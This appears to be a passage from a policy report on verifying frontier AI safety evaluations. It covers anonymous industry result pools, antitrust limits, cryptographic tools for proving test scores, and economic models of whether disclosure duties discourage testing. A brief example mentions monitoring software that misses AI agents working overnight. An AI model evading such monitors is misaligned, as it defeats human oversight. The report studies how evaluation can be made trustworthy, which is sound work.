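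METR's report would have missed two of these thresholds, because it had only four participants and its newest data were about two months old when it came out. It would just have met the 25% limit if the four companies were weighted equally. The whole frontier AI industry therefore has barely enough companies to form a pool that lawyers would once have been comfortable with. Missing the thresholds doesn't suggest that the report was illegal, since it wasn't a survey of prices or wages and METR published it for everyone.

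The agencies withdrew the health care statements in 2023. In December 2024, they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000 and included their own safety zones, according to DLA Piper (2026). The agencies argued that those guidelines relied on outdated analysis and on policy statements they had already withdrawn, according to the American Action Forum. They offered no replacement and told companies to consult the statutes and court decisions, the law firm Winston & Strawn reports. Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, later complained that the "abrupt withdrawal" had left companies without guidance, in a statement that Pillsbury quoted.

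In February 2026, the two agencies asked for public comments on new guidance, with a deadline of April 24. The Justice Department listed information and data sharing among the topics. New guidelines would reassure lawyers but wouldn't remove the risk, because private parties can also sue under the antitrust laws and claim triple damages. Companies planning a pool can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a specific proposal. Requesting one would be sensible for a second four-company report, especially if it included scores for unreleased models.

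The legal risk grows if members act together on what they learn. For example, the shared limits that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed would restrict what the leading companies sell, whatever the reason for them. Courts have been reluctant to accept safety as a reason for avoiding competition. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that competitive bidding between engineers would lead to dangerous buildings. A pool can avoid most of this risk by publishing its findings and letting each company decide for itself what to do, or by leaving joint limits to legislators.

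### What to pool and what to publish by name

Pooling results works well for findings that would embarrass or expose one company but teach something to all of them. If three of four developers found that their monitoring software missed agents working overnight, every developer should check its own software, and can do so without knowing which three were affected. The same goes for a jailbreak that works on several models, or a test that repeatedly underestimates what models can do. Developers are more likely to admit such failures if they won't be named.

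A pool protects scores and dates less well, as the arithmetic shows. An intermediary with only four members should probably avoid averages of sensitive scores. It could instead describe what happened in words and give each member its own results privately, as METR did.

Anonymity also prevents outsiders from holding a particular company responsible. A hospital choosing a model can't avoid the one with the weakest safeguards, and an investor can't question a chief executive about a failure that may be another company's. If the next edition again reports the problem at one company, readers can't tell whether it is the same company as last year. INPO, the US nuclear industry's safety body, partly compensates because chief executives know whose plants perform badly and can shame those peers in person. Rival AI executives could try the same, but regular private meetings about each other's unreleased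 models would raise competition-law concerns.

A regulator could hold the names instead. The intermediary would publish the anonymous version and send the EU's AI Office or a state agency a list matching each finding to a company. Carmakers in PARTS would resist this, since they share data partly because their regulator can't see who is doing badly. As a compromise, ASIAS bars everyone from using the data for punishment, but an AI regulator shouldn't promise that for a finding that a model is about to cause serious harm. It could instead promise not to fine a company for a weakness that the company reported to the pool and fixed within an agreed time.

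Pooled results should not replace a developer's own report on a model it sells. The public needs to know whether that model crossed a danger threshold, and an average that includes three other companies doesn't show this. The NRC dropped public notices because the industry already had the information privately, and a developer could make the same excuse by pointing to a pooled report when asked for its own results.

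## Proving a test result without showing the model or the test

Evaluators such as METR, and the intermediaries that run industry pools, promise to keep companies' secrets. Readers then have to trust that the evaluator reported its findings honestly. Cryptography can replace some of this trust by letting a company prove a narrow claim, such as that a certain model got a certain score, without publishing the model. The simplest technique needs almost no computing and has worked for decades, while the most ambitious still needs 70 to 95 times as much computing as running the model normally.

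### Commitments

A commitment lets a company withhold a document now and prove later that it hasn't changed it. The company runs the document through a hash function, a standard program that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two documents that produce the same one. The company publishes the string and keeps the document private. When it releases the document, anyone can run the same program and check that the strings match.

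Short statements need extra protection because they are easy to guess. If the developer of Tern 4 committed to the sentence "Tern 4 scored 71%", a rival could hash that sentence with every score from 0% to 100% and see which result matched the published hash. The developer therefore adds a long random number to the sentence before hashing, and later reveals both.

A developer could use a commitment to show that it chose its danger threshold, or the ranges it publishes, before seeing the results. Commitments would also be useful under SB 53, because developers keep the unredacted text for five years and California gets no copy. If a developer published a hash of the full text beside the redacted version, an investigator could later tell whether anyone had altered the original. SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish a hash, though doing so would take a few minutes and reveal nothing.

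The document may still have been false when the company hashed it. A company could also commit to ten different test plans and later reveal only the most flattering, so any rule on registering plans would have to limit each company to one plan per test.

### Secure enclaves

An evaluator who tests a model through the developer's ordinary interface sends the developer every question. Even if the developer promises not to keep them, a copy may end up in its training data by accident. The developer could avoid this by giving the evaluator the model's weights, but those are its most valuable secret. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no developer that has handed over a frontier model's weights just to keep a benchmark private.

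A secure enclave is a protected area inside a computer where each side can put its secret without the other seeing it. The chip's manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, and the chip uses them to sign messages that no other chip could sign. The enclave encrypts everything in its memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. Before either side uploads anything, the enclave signs a hash of all the software it is running, and each side compares this with the hash of the software it agreed to. If they match, the evaluator uploads the questions and the developer uploads the weights. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

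This works only if the agreed software doesn't leak anything itself. Both sides therefore need to inspect it, but developers often consider the code that runs their models secret too. One solution is to let the developer black out parts of the code, as long as the enclave checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) adds a public log. Its enclave hashes the model, the test code and the test questions, then signs a statement that links those hashes to the score and posts it in the log. A customer who later uses the model inside another enclave can check that the model's hash matches the one in the log.

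Their prototype was slow and expensive because the Amazon enclaves they used ran on ordinary processors, not graphics processors. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a graphics processor outside an enclave. The prototype produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 on the graphics processor. The researchers expect enclaves with graphics processors to reduce the cost difference from 48 times to about five. They also had to compress the model, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The compressed model answered 51% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 59% for the uncompressed version. A drop like that could be dangerous in a safety evaluation, because the compressed model might fall below a threshold that the full version would cross.

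Such enclaves now exist, and two pilots have used them. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the 2024 pilot, in which OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AISI. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset as harmless stand-ins for a real model and test. The process took 28 minutes. The computers needed just over one minute, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though they were all on the same call and had no real secrets to protect.

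In a 2026 pilot, the AI auditing institute AVERI tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions about weapons, cyberattacks and other dangers. The questions came from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, which had never shown them to any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own private questions the same way. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that Google couldn't see the questions and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights. The pilot shows that the method can work, but the technical report gives no scores, so the public can't use it to judge how safe the model is. The report also puts the extra computing overhead at under 5%, but that figure comes from Nvidia and wasn't measured in the pilot.

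The guarantee was weaker than the name "double-blind" suggests. An enclave protects its users as long as the chip's manufacturer and the cloud company don't work together against them. Here, Google owned both the cloud and the model, and its own services signed and verified the report on what software the enclave was running. Google also found it too difficult to remove all its proprietary code, so AVERI had to accept some software it couldn't inspect. Using a competitor's cloud would be better, although Google might then worry more about its weights.

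Researchers have found several ways to extract secrets from enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several manufacturers' chips, so that readers can choose which one to trust. But this also raises the risk of theft, since a flaw in any of the chips could expose the weights.

Model size is another obstacle. Flash Lite ran on a single graphics processor, while the largest models need many working together. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), written before the Gemini pilot, said this method would have to become much more efficient before evaluators could use it on frontier models. Enclaves are therefore ready for small models and fixed lists of questions, but not for a biological test in which the largest models use tools for hours.

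### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing why. Suppose you want to prove to a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls are different colours. Your friend holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them to you again. You say whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

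The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights. The model produces its reply through billions of multiplications and additions, and the developer's software turns these into equations that connect the weights, the prompt and the reply. The software combines the equations so that an error in any of them would almost certainly show up at a few random points. A checker tests only those points, and random masking keeps the values there from revealing the weights. In a zkSNARK, the whole proof is a short file that anyone can check without contacting the developer.

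*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) combined such proofs across a whole dataset to show that a model with secret weights had reached a stated score. The questions were public, so the method suits a standard benchmark better than a private virology test.

Proving has since become much faster. *Sable* (2026) compares several systems by proving time per parameter per token. zkLLM (2024) took 30.2 trillionths of a second on a model with 13 billion parameters. FlashProve, which Anthropic released with outside collaborators in November 2026, took 0.56 trillionths, counting only the parameters the model uses for each token. Some of the improvement comes from a faster chip.

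Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token. One H100 graphics processor handled about 110 tokens a second, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 to 21 seconds. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. By Anthropic's account, an earlier system called VerInf needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, a task that would take FlashProve about nine seconds.

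These speeds are high enough for some real evaluations. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 eight attempts at its RNA task, with a million tokens each. If that model were the size of Maverick, one H100 could process all eight million tokens in about 20 hours. But Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve handles only 1,024 tokens of context at a time. It also works only on models that, like Maverick, use only part of their network for each token. FlashProve hides the model's weights but not its architecture, which Anthropic's policy forbids outside reviewers to disclose.

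A more awkward problem is that FlashProve proves what a slightly different model would do. Companies normally run models with floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, while FlashProve uses whole numbers and always picks the most likely token. *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* (Ticong) reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's choices at every token. FlashProve can allow some deviations, but then the proof no longer establishes how the text was generated. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent researcher's preprint, claims that checking a sample of the calculations can prove replies from models as companies run them.

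Anthropic describes FlashProve as a research prototype and has not announced plans to use it with Claude. The team wrote security proofs for the system but does not guarantee that the paper, proofs and working code match. A developer could reasonably use it for a demonstration, but a regulator shouldn't rely on it yet.

### Secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation lets several companies calculate a joint result without revealing their own numbers. Suppose companies A, B and C have scores of 20%, 30% and 70% on a cyberattack test and want to publish the average. Each company splits its score into three shares. It picks two shares at random from 0 to 999, then chooses the third so that the last three digits of the three shares' sum equal its score. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other two companies.

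| Score | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 20 | 417 | 862 | 741 | 2,020 |
| B: 30 | 905 | 338 | 787 | 2,030 |
| C: 70 | 156 | 629 | 285 | 1,070 |
| Total | 1,478 | 1,829 | 1,813 | 5,120 |

Each company adds up the shares in its own column and announces the total. The three totals add up to 5,120, and the last three digits give the combined score of 120, so the average is 40%. A has seen only 905 from B and 156 from C. A can learn nothing about either company's score from those numbers, because B and C could have sent the same numbers whatever their scores were.

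The Boston Women's Workforce Council, a partnership between the mayor's office and local employers, used a similar method to measure the city's gender pay gap. Employers didn't want anyone to see their payrolls, so software from Boston University added random numbers to each employer's pay figures, then sent the disguised figures to the university and the random numbers to the council. Neither could work out what an employer paid without the other's numbers. For the council's 2016 report, 69 employers submitted data on more than 110,000 workers. The women earned about 77 cents for every dollar the men earned.

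Adding up shares takes almost no computing, and the Boston study shows that ordinary companies can do it. Running a whole language model this way is much harder. But Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that techniques for keeping data private can also be used to check, with little extra computation, that a provider ran the model it advertised.

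AI developers could use the method to replace the intermediary that holds everyone's scores. They could also calculate the highest score, which an average doesn't show, without revealing whose it was. But rivals could still work out individual scores from a published total by subtraction, and the method doesn't verify that a company entered its true score. If C typed 10 instead of 70, the average would be 20% and nobody would notice. Requiring C to enter a score signed by an enclave could address this, but it would make the system much more complicated.

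### Honest arithmetic on a weak test

All four techniques would verify the result of a bad evaluation just as they would a good one. Suppose the developer of Tern 4 had tested the finished model instead of the helpful-only version, given it one attempt at each question and skipped the fine-tuning. The model might refuse half the questions and score 35%. An enclave would sign that score, and every hash would match. A reader who saw only the signed score would think the model was far below the 75% threshold, although better elicitation would have brought it within four points.

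A company can also run many honest tests and publish only the best result. Trask, Messing and their co-authors cite research showing that one frontier lab tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the top score. A proof that this score was correct would have made the ranking look more trustworthy, even though it would have been just as misleading.

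It is also hard to show that the tested model is the one people use. A developer could attach a zero-knowledge proof to every reply, but few customers would pay for that much computing. Proving one reply in 10,000, chosen at random by an outside checker, would add only about 1% to the computing bill. This won't be practical until the proofs match the way companies run their models. The checker would also need the commitment to the weights from someone other than the developer, such as the evaluator who tested the model.

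Even then, the proof would cover only the model's weights, not the safeguards around them. A developer can change its hidden instructions to the model or turn off a filter without touching the weights, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that little research has examined whether outsiders could detect such changes. Anthropic ran contractors' chats for eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, and checking the model's weights would not have revealed the problem.

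## Why a duty to publish can discourage testing

If a company has to publish every test result, skipping a test may be the easiest way to avoid publishing a bad one. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly for ordinary products such as used cars and medicines. In some of their models, a duty to publish stops companies from testing altogether, but small changes to the assumptions reverse that conclusion.

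### Why buyers distrust silence

One argument against a duty to publish is that companies will publish anyway. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples. Buyers can't see inside, but they know the seller has counted. If he says nothing, they assume the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have said so. If he says there are at least six, they assume there are exactly six, because he would have claimed seven if he had them. So he might as well state the true number, however low it is. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, likewise concludes that buyers assume any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable.

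The argument also works with many sellers. In *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, Golding (1982) assumes that product quality is spread evenly between the worst and the best. If nobody discloses, every product sells as average, so companies in the better half have a reason to disclose. The average of the remaining products then drops to a quarter of the way up the range, so the better half of those companies disclose too. This continues until only the worst product is undisclosed, and buyers can infer its quality from the lack of disclosure.

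For this to work, sellers must be unable to lie, claims must cost nothing to explain or check, and buyers must reason correctly. Buyers must also know that sellers know the quality of their products.

Jin, Luca and Martin tested buyers' reasoning in a laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2015). One participant saw a number and chose whether to reveal it to another, who then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for an accurate guess, and the first participant earned more for a high one. Participants played 45 rounds and took both roles, but guessers still overestimated hidden numbers, and the other players took advantage of this. Guesses improved when the researchers told participants how often players with each number had revealed it. People reading a system card get no such help, and many won't notice that a test is missing.

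Buyers also judge silence less harshly if some companies don't know their product's quality. As Golding observes, a company with a poor result can then always claim that it never ran the test. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 100 and a quarter of tests are inconclusive. In Golding's model, a company that knows its quality is below about 33 stays silent. Half of the silent companies don't know their quality, which averages 50, and the other half know that theirs is low, averaging about 17. Buyers therefore value a silent company's product at about 33, so a company with a quality of 30 does better by hiding its result.

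### How a duty makes ignorance believable

*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) models a company that can choose whether to test. Paradoxically, the company avoids testing and disclosing the results only if disclosure is mandatory.

When there is no duty to publish test results, a company that hasn't tested can't prove that it hasn't. Buyers suspect it of hiding a bad result, so it tests and publishes to remove the suspicion. A duty to publish would make hiding the result illegal. Buyers who trust the law to work will then believe that a company that publishes nothing hasn't tested, and will treat its product as average. The duty therefore protects companies that don't test from suspicion, which gives them less reason to test.

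Suppose a product is worth 100 to buyers if they know it is safe and 20 if they know it is dangerous. One product in five is dangerous, and a perfectly accurate test costs 2. (Testing is free in Matthews and Postlewaite's model, but a small cost makes the choice clearer.) Under a duty to publish, the company's expected earnings are:

Without testing: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84

With testing: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 − 2 = 82

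Testing replaces a certain 84 with a gamble that averages 84, and the company pays 2 for it. It doesn't test.

If there were no duty to publish and buyers still paid 84 for a product with no published result, the company could test in secret, charge 100 if the result was good, and charge 84 without publishing if it was bad. That would earn 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 84 − 2 = 94.8 on average, so every company would do it. Buyers would then realise that the companies that published nothing had dangerous products, and would pay only 20 for a product with no published result. The company would then earn 82 on average by testing and publishing, and 20 by publishing nothing, so it would test.

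The company earns 2 more with the duty to publish than without it. Legislators should therefore be a little suspicious if an industry welcomes that duty but opposes a duty to test.

The test also achieves very little in this example, because people buy and use the product whatever the result. Discouraging a test is harmful only if someone would have done something useful with the results. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes between information that can raise a thing's value and information that only reveals its value early. He concludes that voluntary disclosure leads people to gather too much information, and that it is desirable to require sellers to disclose. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) describes sellers in the same position. They gain nothing on average from a costly test, but they take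 it because buyers can't see whether they skipped it.

### Changing the assumptions

The most useful response to a bad result is to fix the product. If a company can do this for 10 and show buyers that the fix worked, testing earns 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (100 − 10) − 2 = 96, compared with 84 for not testing. Under a duty to publish, testing remains worthwhile as long as the fix costs less than 70.

A penalty for not testing also works if the company expects it to cost more than 2. A fine of 40 with a 10% chance of detection has an expected cost of 4, which cuts the earnings from not testing to 80. But the regulator has to specify the right test. Polinsky and Shavell note in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010) that American rules required bicycle makers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. SB 53 holds AI developers only to the tests in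 their own frameworks, so a developer can avoid the penalty by promising less testing.

Customers may also pay extra for proof. If cautious buyers such as hospitals avoid untested products, an untested one might sell for 70 instead of 84, and the company would test. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) cites evidence from the drug industry that the most successful tenth of new medicines accounted for 52% of the total value. If the best products earn that much more than the rest, a company has good reason to risk a test.

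| Situation | Earnings without testing | Earnings with testing | Does the company test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to publish | 20 | 82 | Yes |
| Duty to publish | 84 | 82 | No |
| Duty, and a fault costs 10 to fix | 84 | 96 | Yes |
| Duty, and an expected penalty of 4 for not testing | 80 | 82 | Yes |
| Duty, and buyers pay only 70 for an untested product | 70 | 82 | Yes |
| Duty, and extra damages of 15 for selling a product known to be dangerous | 84 | 79 | No |

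The last row shows the effect of liability that depends on what the company knew. Suppose a company that knowingly sells a dangerous product expects to pay 15 more in damages than one that never tested. Testing then earns 82 − 0.2 × 15 = 79, so the company would test only if the expected penalty for not testing exceeded 5. Courts could weaken the incentive not to test by asking what the company should have known, because a developer that skipped a standard test would find that question harder to answer.

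Strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it was, removes the advantage of not testing. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, buyers no longer care whether a product is dangerous because they expect full compensation, so a duty to publish does not affect testing. In the example, buyers would pay 100 for any product, and the company would owe 80 if it turned out to be dangerous. An untested product would earn 100 − 0.2 × 80 = 84, while testing and fixing any fault would earn 96. But full compensation is implausible for an AI catastrophe, since the damages could exceed everything the developer owns.

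Penalties for hiding results can also backfire. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, finds that a seller who is liable for withholding an estimate of an asset's value may disclose it less often as the damages rise, presumably because the chance of collecting damages later makes buyers willing to pay more when the seller discloses nothing.

### Companies that test and keep quiet

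The basic example makes voluntary disclosure look better than it is because it assumes buyers know that every company can test cheaply. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, companies have different testing costs, and buyers can't see them.

Take 100 companies, and suppose half of them have no affordable test. Without a duty to publish, the other 50 test their products. Forty find that their products are safe and publish the results. The other ten find that theirs are dangerous and hide among the 50 that couldn't test. Buyers can't tell these 60 apart, so they pay the average value:

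(50 × 84 + 10 × 20) / 60 ≈ 73

Buyers of the ten dangerous products pay 73 for something worth 20, while the companies that really couldn't test get 73 for products worth 84 on average. With the duty, nobody tests, so there are no results to hide. All the products sell for 84, including 20 that not even their makers know are dangerous.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better, and they found no simple way to describe when each one is. In their model, a duty to disclose reduces testing, but some companies still test because knowing a product's risk lets them choose a more profitable price. Voluntary disclosure is better if the extra good news helps enough people buy products they would otherwise have avoided. That is a reasonable benefit to count for most products, but a regulator worried about dangerous AI models has more use for the bad news,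 which voluntary disclosure leaves hidden. Companies that find a problem do at least know about it and might fix it.

Many real duties fall between these cases because regulators enforce them only some of the time. In a model by Dahm and colleagues, an agency sometimes catches a company hiding a bad result and fines it. Stricter enforcement makes companies hide fewer results, but it also makes them test less, for two reasons. Companies that would hide a bad result are more likely to be fined for it. And when inspectors find nothing wrong, buyers are more likely to believe that a silent company has no results, which the researchers call the "confidence effect".

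In the example, if inspectors caught five of the ten companies hiding danger and the others behaved as before, the price of silence would rise from 73 to (50 × 84 + 5 × 20) / 55 ≈ 78. The higher price would make it more profitable not to test, and it would also reward the five companies that inspectors missed. A regulator that inspects more often therefore sometimes has to raise its fines too, to keep companies from hiding more.

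Dahm and colleagues find that enforcement often does more good than harm. But they also construct a case where full enforcement would stop an entire market from testing, so a regulator does better by setting the fine below the maximum and leaving some results hidden.

### When secret testing helps the regulator

*Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) shows that a regulator can sometimes benefit from letting a company test in private. In her model, tests are free and the company can keep testing until a deadline, when the regulator decides whether to withdraw the product. The company and the regulator would agree on that decision if they knew whether the product was safe, but the company will tolerate more doubt about its safety.

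Suppose the regulator will withdraw a product if the chance that it is safe drops below 80%, while the company would withdraw it only below 30%. The chance starts at 90%, and each test without a clear answer lowers it slightly. If the regulator sees every test, the company may stop testing at 80%, because one more unclear result would make the regulator withdraw a product the company still wants to sell. The company might then miss proof that the product is dangerous.

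If tests are private, the company can keep running them. If it finds proof of danger, it tells the regulator, since it doesn't want to sell the product in that case either. Otherwise it says nothing, and the product stays on sale. The regulator would rather have withdrawn some of these products, but it also learns of dangers that the company would never have found under public testing.

If the regulator is initially inclined to keep the product on the market, private testing leaves both the company and the regulator better off when their standards are far enough apart. When their standards are close, the company would have tested just as much if the results were public, and secrecy only lets it hide results that would have changed the regulator's mind. The benefit depends on the company being willing to withdraw a product it knows is dangerous, and an AI developer that expects a rival to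 release something similar next month might not be willing.

### How well the models fit AI developers

The basic example leaves out that AI developers need to know what a model can do in order to improve it and sell it. If a test leads to product improvements worth 5, testing under a duty to publish earns 87, which is more than the 84 from not testing. Developers would probably still run tests of programming ability for this reason. A virology test on a helpful-only model does much less for sales, so a duty is more likely to discourage it.

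Developers can also choose how hard their tests are to pass. DeMarzo and colleagues find that sellers who design their own pass/fail tests make them too easy, and that a regulator could make prices more accurate by setting a minimum standard. The sellers in their model can stay silent after failing, but a developer who must publish the result has at least as much reason to prefer an easy test.

Outsiders can test a released model, which makes it riskier for the developer not to test. Suppose outsiders find half of all dangers, and each public discovery costs the developer an extra 30 in emergency repairs and lost trust. Not testing then earns 84 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 30 = 81, slightly less than the 82 from testing. Rivals may be eager to find these dangers. Plambeck and Taylor (2015), in *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards*, argue that companies test one another's products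 to get violators blocked from sale, and that testing by a regulator can crowd this out. AI developers have less to gain from testing a rival's model when exposing a weakness won't take it off the market. Outsiders also can't test a model that only the developer's staff can use.

The worst AI harms would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the developer. Suppose the danger in the example affects only people who don't buy the product. Buyers would pay 100 for any product and have no reason to distrust a developer that published no results. Testing would cost the developer 2 and earn it nothing, so it wouldn't test with or without a duty to publish. If a dangerous product did 500 of harm, testing the product and withdrawing it if it was dangerous would save society 0.2 × (500 − 100) = 80 on average, for a cost of 2. Publishing a bad result might bring pressure from journalists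 and legislators, but a developer that expects this pressure has another reason not to test.

Developers also know a lot about a model before they formally test it for danger, because they have watched it during training and tested its predecessors. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that mandatory disclosure is no longer ideal when owners start out knowing more than buyers.

Suppose half of developers privately put the chance that their model is dangerous at 5% and the other half at 35%, so the average is still 20%. Under a duty to publish, a confident developer expects 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 20 − 2 = 94 from testing, so it tests. Buyers infer that the untested models come from the worried developers and pay only 0.65 × 100 + 0.35 × 20 = 72 for them. A worried developer would expect 72 − 2 = 70 from testing, so it still doesn't test.

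## Evidence on whether companies test less when results are disclosed

Some American beef companies stopped testing for dangerous bacteria because a positive result would have reached the government. Few other cases are this clear. Drug companies ran fewer or slower trials after disclosure rules tightened, but mainly because they could learn from their rivals' results. Companies hit by cyberattacks still investigate them, but often avoid writing down what they find. The evidence on AI developers mostly shows how much they publish, which is a poor guide to how much they test.

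### Beef suppliers that refused to sell to testers

American hamburger often contains trimmings from several slaughterhouses. Since 1994, US regulators have barred companies from selling ground beef that contains E. coli O157:H7, a strain that can cause kidney failure. In 2009, no federal rule required the companies that grind beef to test trimmings on arrival, and most tested only after grinding, if at all. Once the trimmings were mixed, a positive result could no longer show which slaughterhouse had sent the contaminated meat.

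The Pulitzer Prizes' *The New York Times, by Michael Moss and members of the Staff* (2010) reproduces an October 2009 investigation into this system. Officials at two large grinding companies told Moss that many big slaughterhouses would sell only to grinders who agreed not to test their shipments. American Foodservice, which ground 365 million pounds of hamburger a year, said it had given up testing trimmings a decade earlier for this reason. Its food safety officer, Timothy Biela, said that if he found E. coli, he would have to tell the government, which would trace it back to the supplier.

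This is direct evidence of under-testing, from someone who took part in it and had little to gain by admitting it. The pressure came from suppliers, who feared that one grinder's discovery would trigger a recall of the meat they had sold to other grinders.

It is harder to say how often suppliers pressured grinders not to test. After a 2007 outbreak that sickened an estimated 940 people, the Department of Agriculture surveyed more than 2,000 plants. Half of the grinders did not test their finished beef, and only 6% said they tested incoming ingredients at least four times a year. But many may have skipped the tests to save money or because the slaughterhouses already did some, and the figures don't separate these reasons from supplier pressure.

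When a slaughterhouse's own tests find no E. coli, the meat may be clean or the tests may be weak. A lobbyist for the largest meat processors said that companies with aggressive testing programmes typically found E. coli in as much as 1% to 2% of their trimmings, while some slaughterhouses implicated in outbreaks had found none.

Unlike American Foodservice, the retail chain Costco began testing trimmings after its hamburger made a woman ill in 1998, and when it found E. coli, it pressed suppliers to fix the problem. Its food safety director said that Tyson, a large meat company, refused to supply it because of the tests. Tyson replied that it did not and could not prohibit grinders from testing. *Costco Will Be Able to Buy and Test Tyson Trim* (Food Safety News, 2009) reports that after the article appeared, Tyson agreed to sell to Costco without restricting its tests. Bad publicity and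 the influence of a very large customer brought about this change after years of government recommendations had failed to do so.

AI developers have even more control over outside testing of their unreleased models than slaughterhouses had over testing by grinders, because the developers choose who gets access. A developer could give access only to evaluators who avoid certain tests, and the public would see only a list of the tests those evaluators ran.

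### Drug trials that started later or not at all

Economists could study whether drug companies ran fewer trials after a 2007 American law required them to post the results. Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, found that companies suspended more of their ongoing drug projects after the law passed and started fewer new ones. The researchers used differences in how much information had been available before the law to separate its effect from other changes in the industry.

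Drug companies ran fewer trials when results were disclosed, but fear of embarrassment was not the main cause. Companies learned from their rivals' failures and dropped similar projects, especially when money was tight. Some of the abandoned trials would have given patients drugs that another company already knew didn't work, so it would be wrong to count them all as a harm of disclosure.

A stricter American rule that took effect in 2017 clarified which trial results companies had to report and required more companies to report on time. *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* (Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, 2025) compares trials before and after the change. Most of its figures concern Phase 2 trials, the middle stage of testing in people.

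| Measure | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 2 trials with results disclosed within 24 months of completion | 68% | 78% |
| Reporting rate for unsuccessful trials | 60% | 75% |
| Reporting rate for successful trials | 85% | 92% |
| Median time to complete a Phase 2 trial | About 700 days | About 900 days |
| Phase 1 trials followed by another trial within a year | Nearly 70% | Below 50% |
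| Active sites in a Phase 2 cancer trial after two years | About 8 | Fewer than 4 |

As intended, the rule led companies to report more results, particularly failures, which they had been more likely to hide. But trials also became slower. The researchers think companies were waiting to see how their rivals' trials turned out.

A company can make more money by waiting for a rival's trial result before running its own trial. Suppose a trial costs $10 million and has a 50% chance of success, and success would earn the company $30 million. The expected profit from running it now is 0.5 × 30 − 10 = $5 million. Now suppose a rival is already testing a drug so similar that either both will work or neither will. If the company runs its trial only after the rival succeeds, its expected profit is 0.5 × (30 − 10) = $10 million. Waiting is better unless the delay costs more than $5 million. A disclosure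 rule makes waiting more attractive because the company is more likely to learn the rival's result.

Cunningham and colleagues found some direct signs of this behaviour. Companies were less likely to start a Phase 2 trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported, a pattern that appeared only from 2017 onwards. Publishing failures can also discourage some trials and encourage others. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of failures among drugs that worked the same way lowered the chance of starting a trial by 1.17 percentage points. The same increase among competing drugs in the same therapeutic class raised it by 1.86 points, presumably because the market looked more open.

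The slowdown is weaker evidence because it comes from comparing trials before and after a single date. Rising costs or new trial technology could also have slowed trials. International trial guidelines changed at about the same time, though the researchers consider those changes too minor to explain such a sharp break. They also suggest that companies may have used fewer sites to limit what competitors could learn, which would be closer to the fear AI developers describe.

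AI developers have less reason than drug companies to wait for each other's results. One company's drug trial can show whether a biological mechanism works at all, but one developer's virology score is only a rough guide to what another developer's model can do. A developer that waited would also risk falling behind, because models become outdated within months. It might still wait for a rival to build and pay for a difficult new test, then copy the method.

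### Fewer hidden trials

Companies also reported trials less selectively after the 2007 law. *Association of the FDA Amendment Act with trial registration* examined 183 trials that supported the approval of new drugs for heart disease and diabetes between 2005 and 2014. Before the law, companies registered 73 of 105 trials (70%) and published 93 (89%). Afterwards, they registered all 78 and published 76 (97%).

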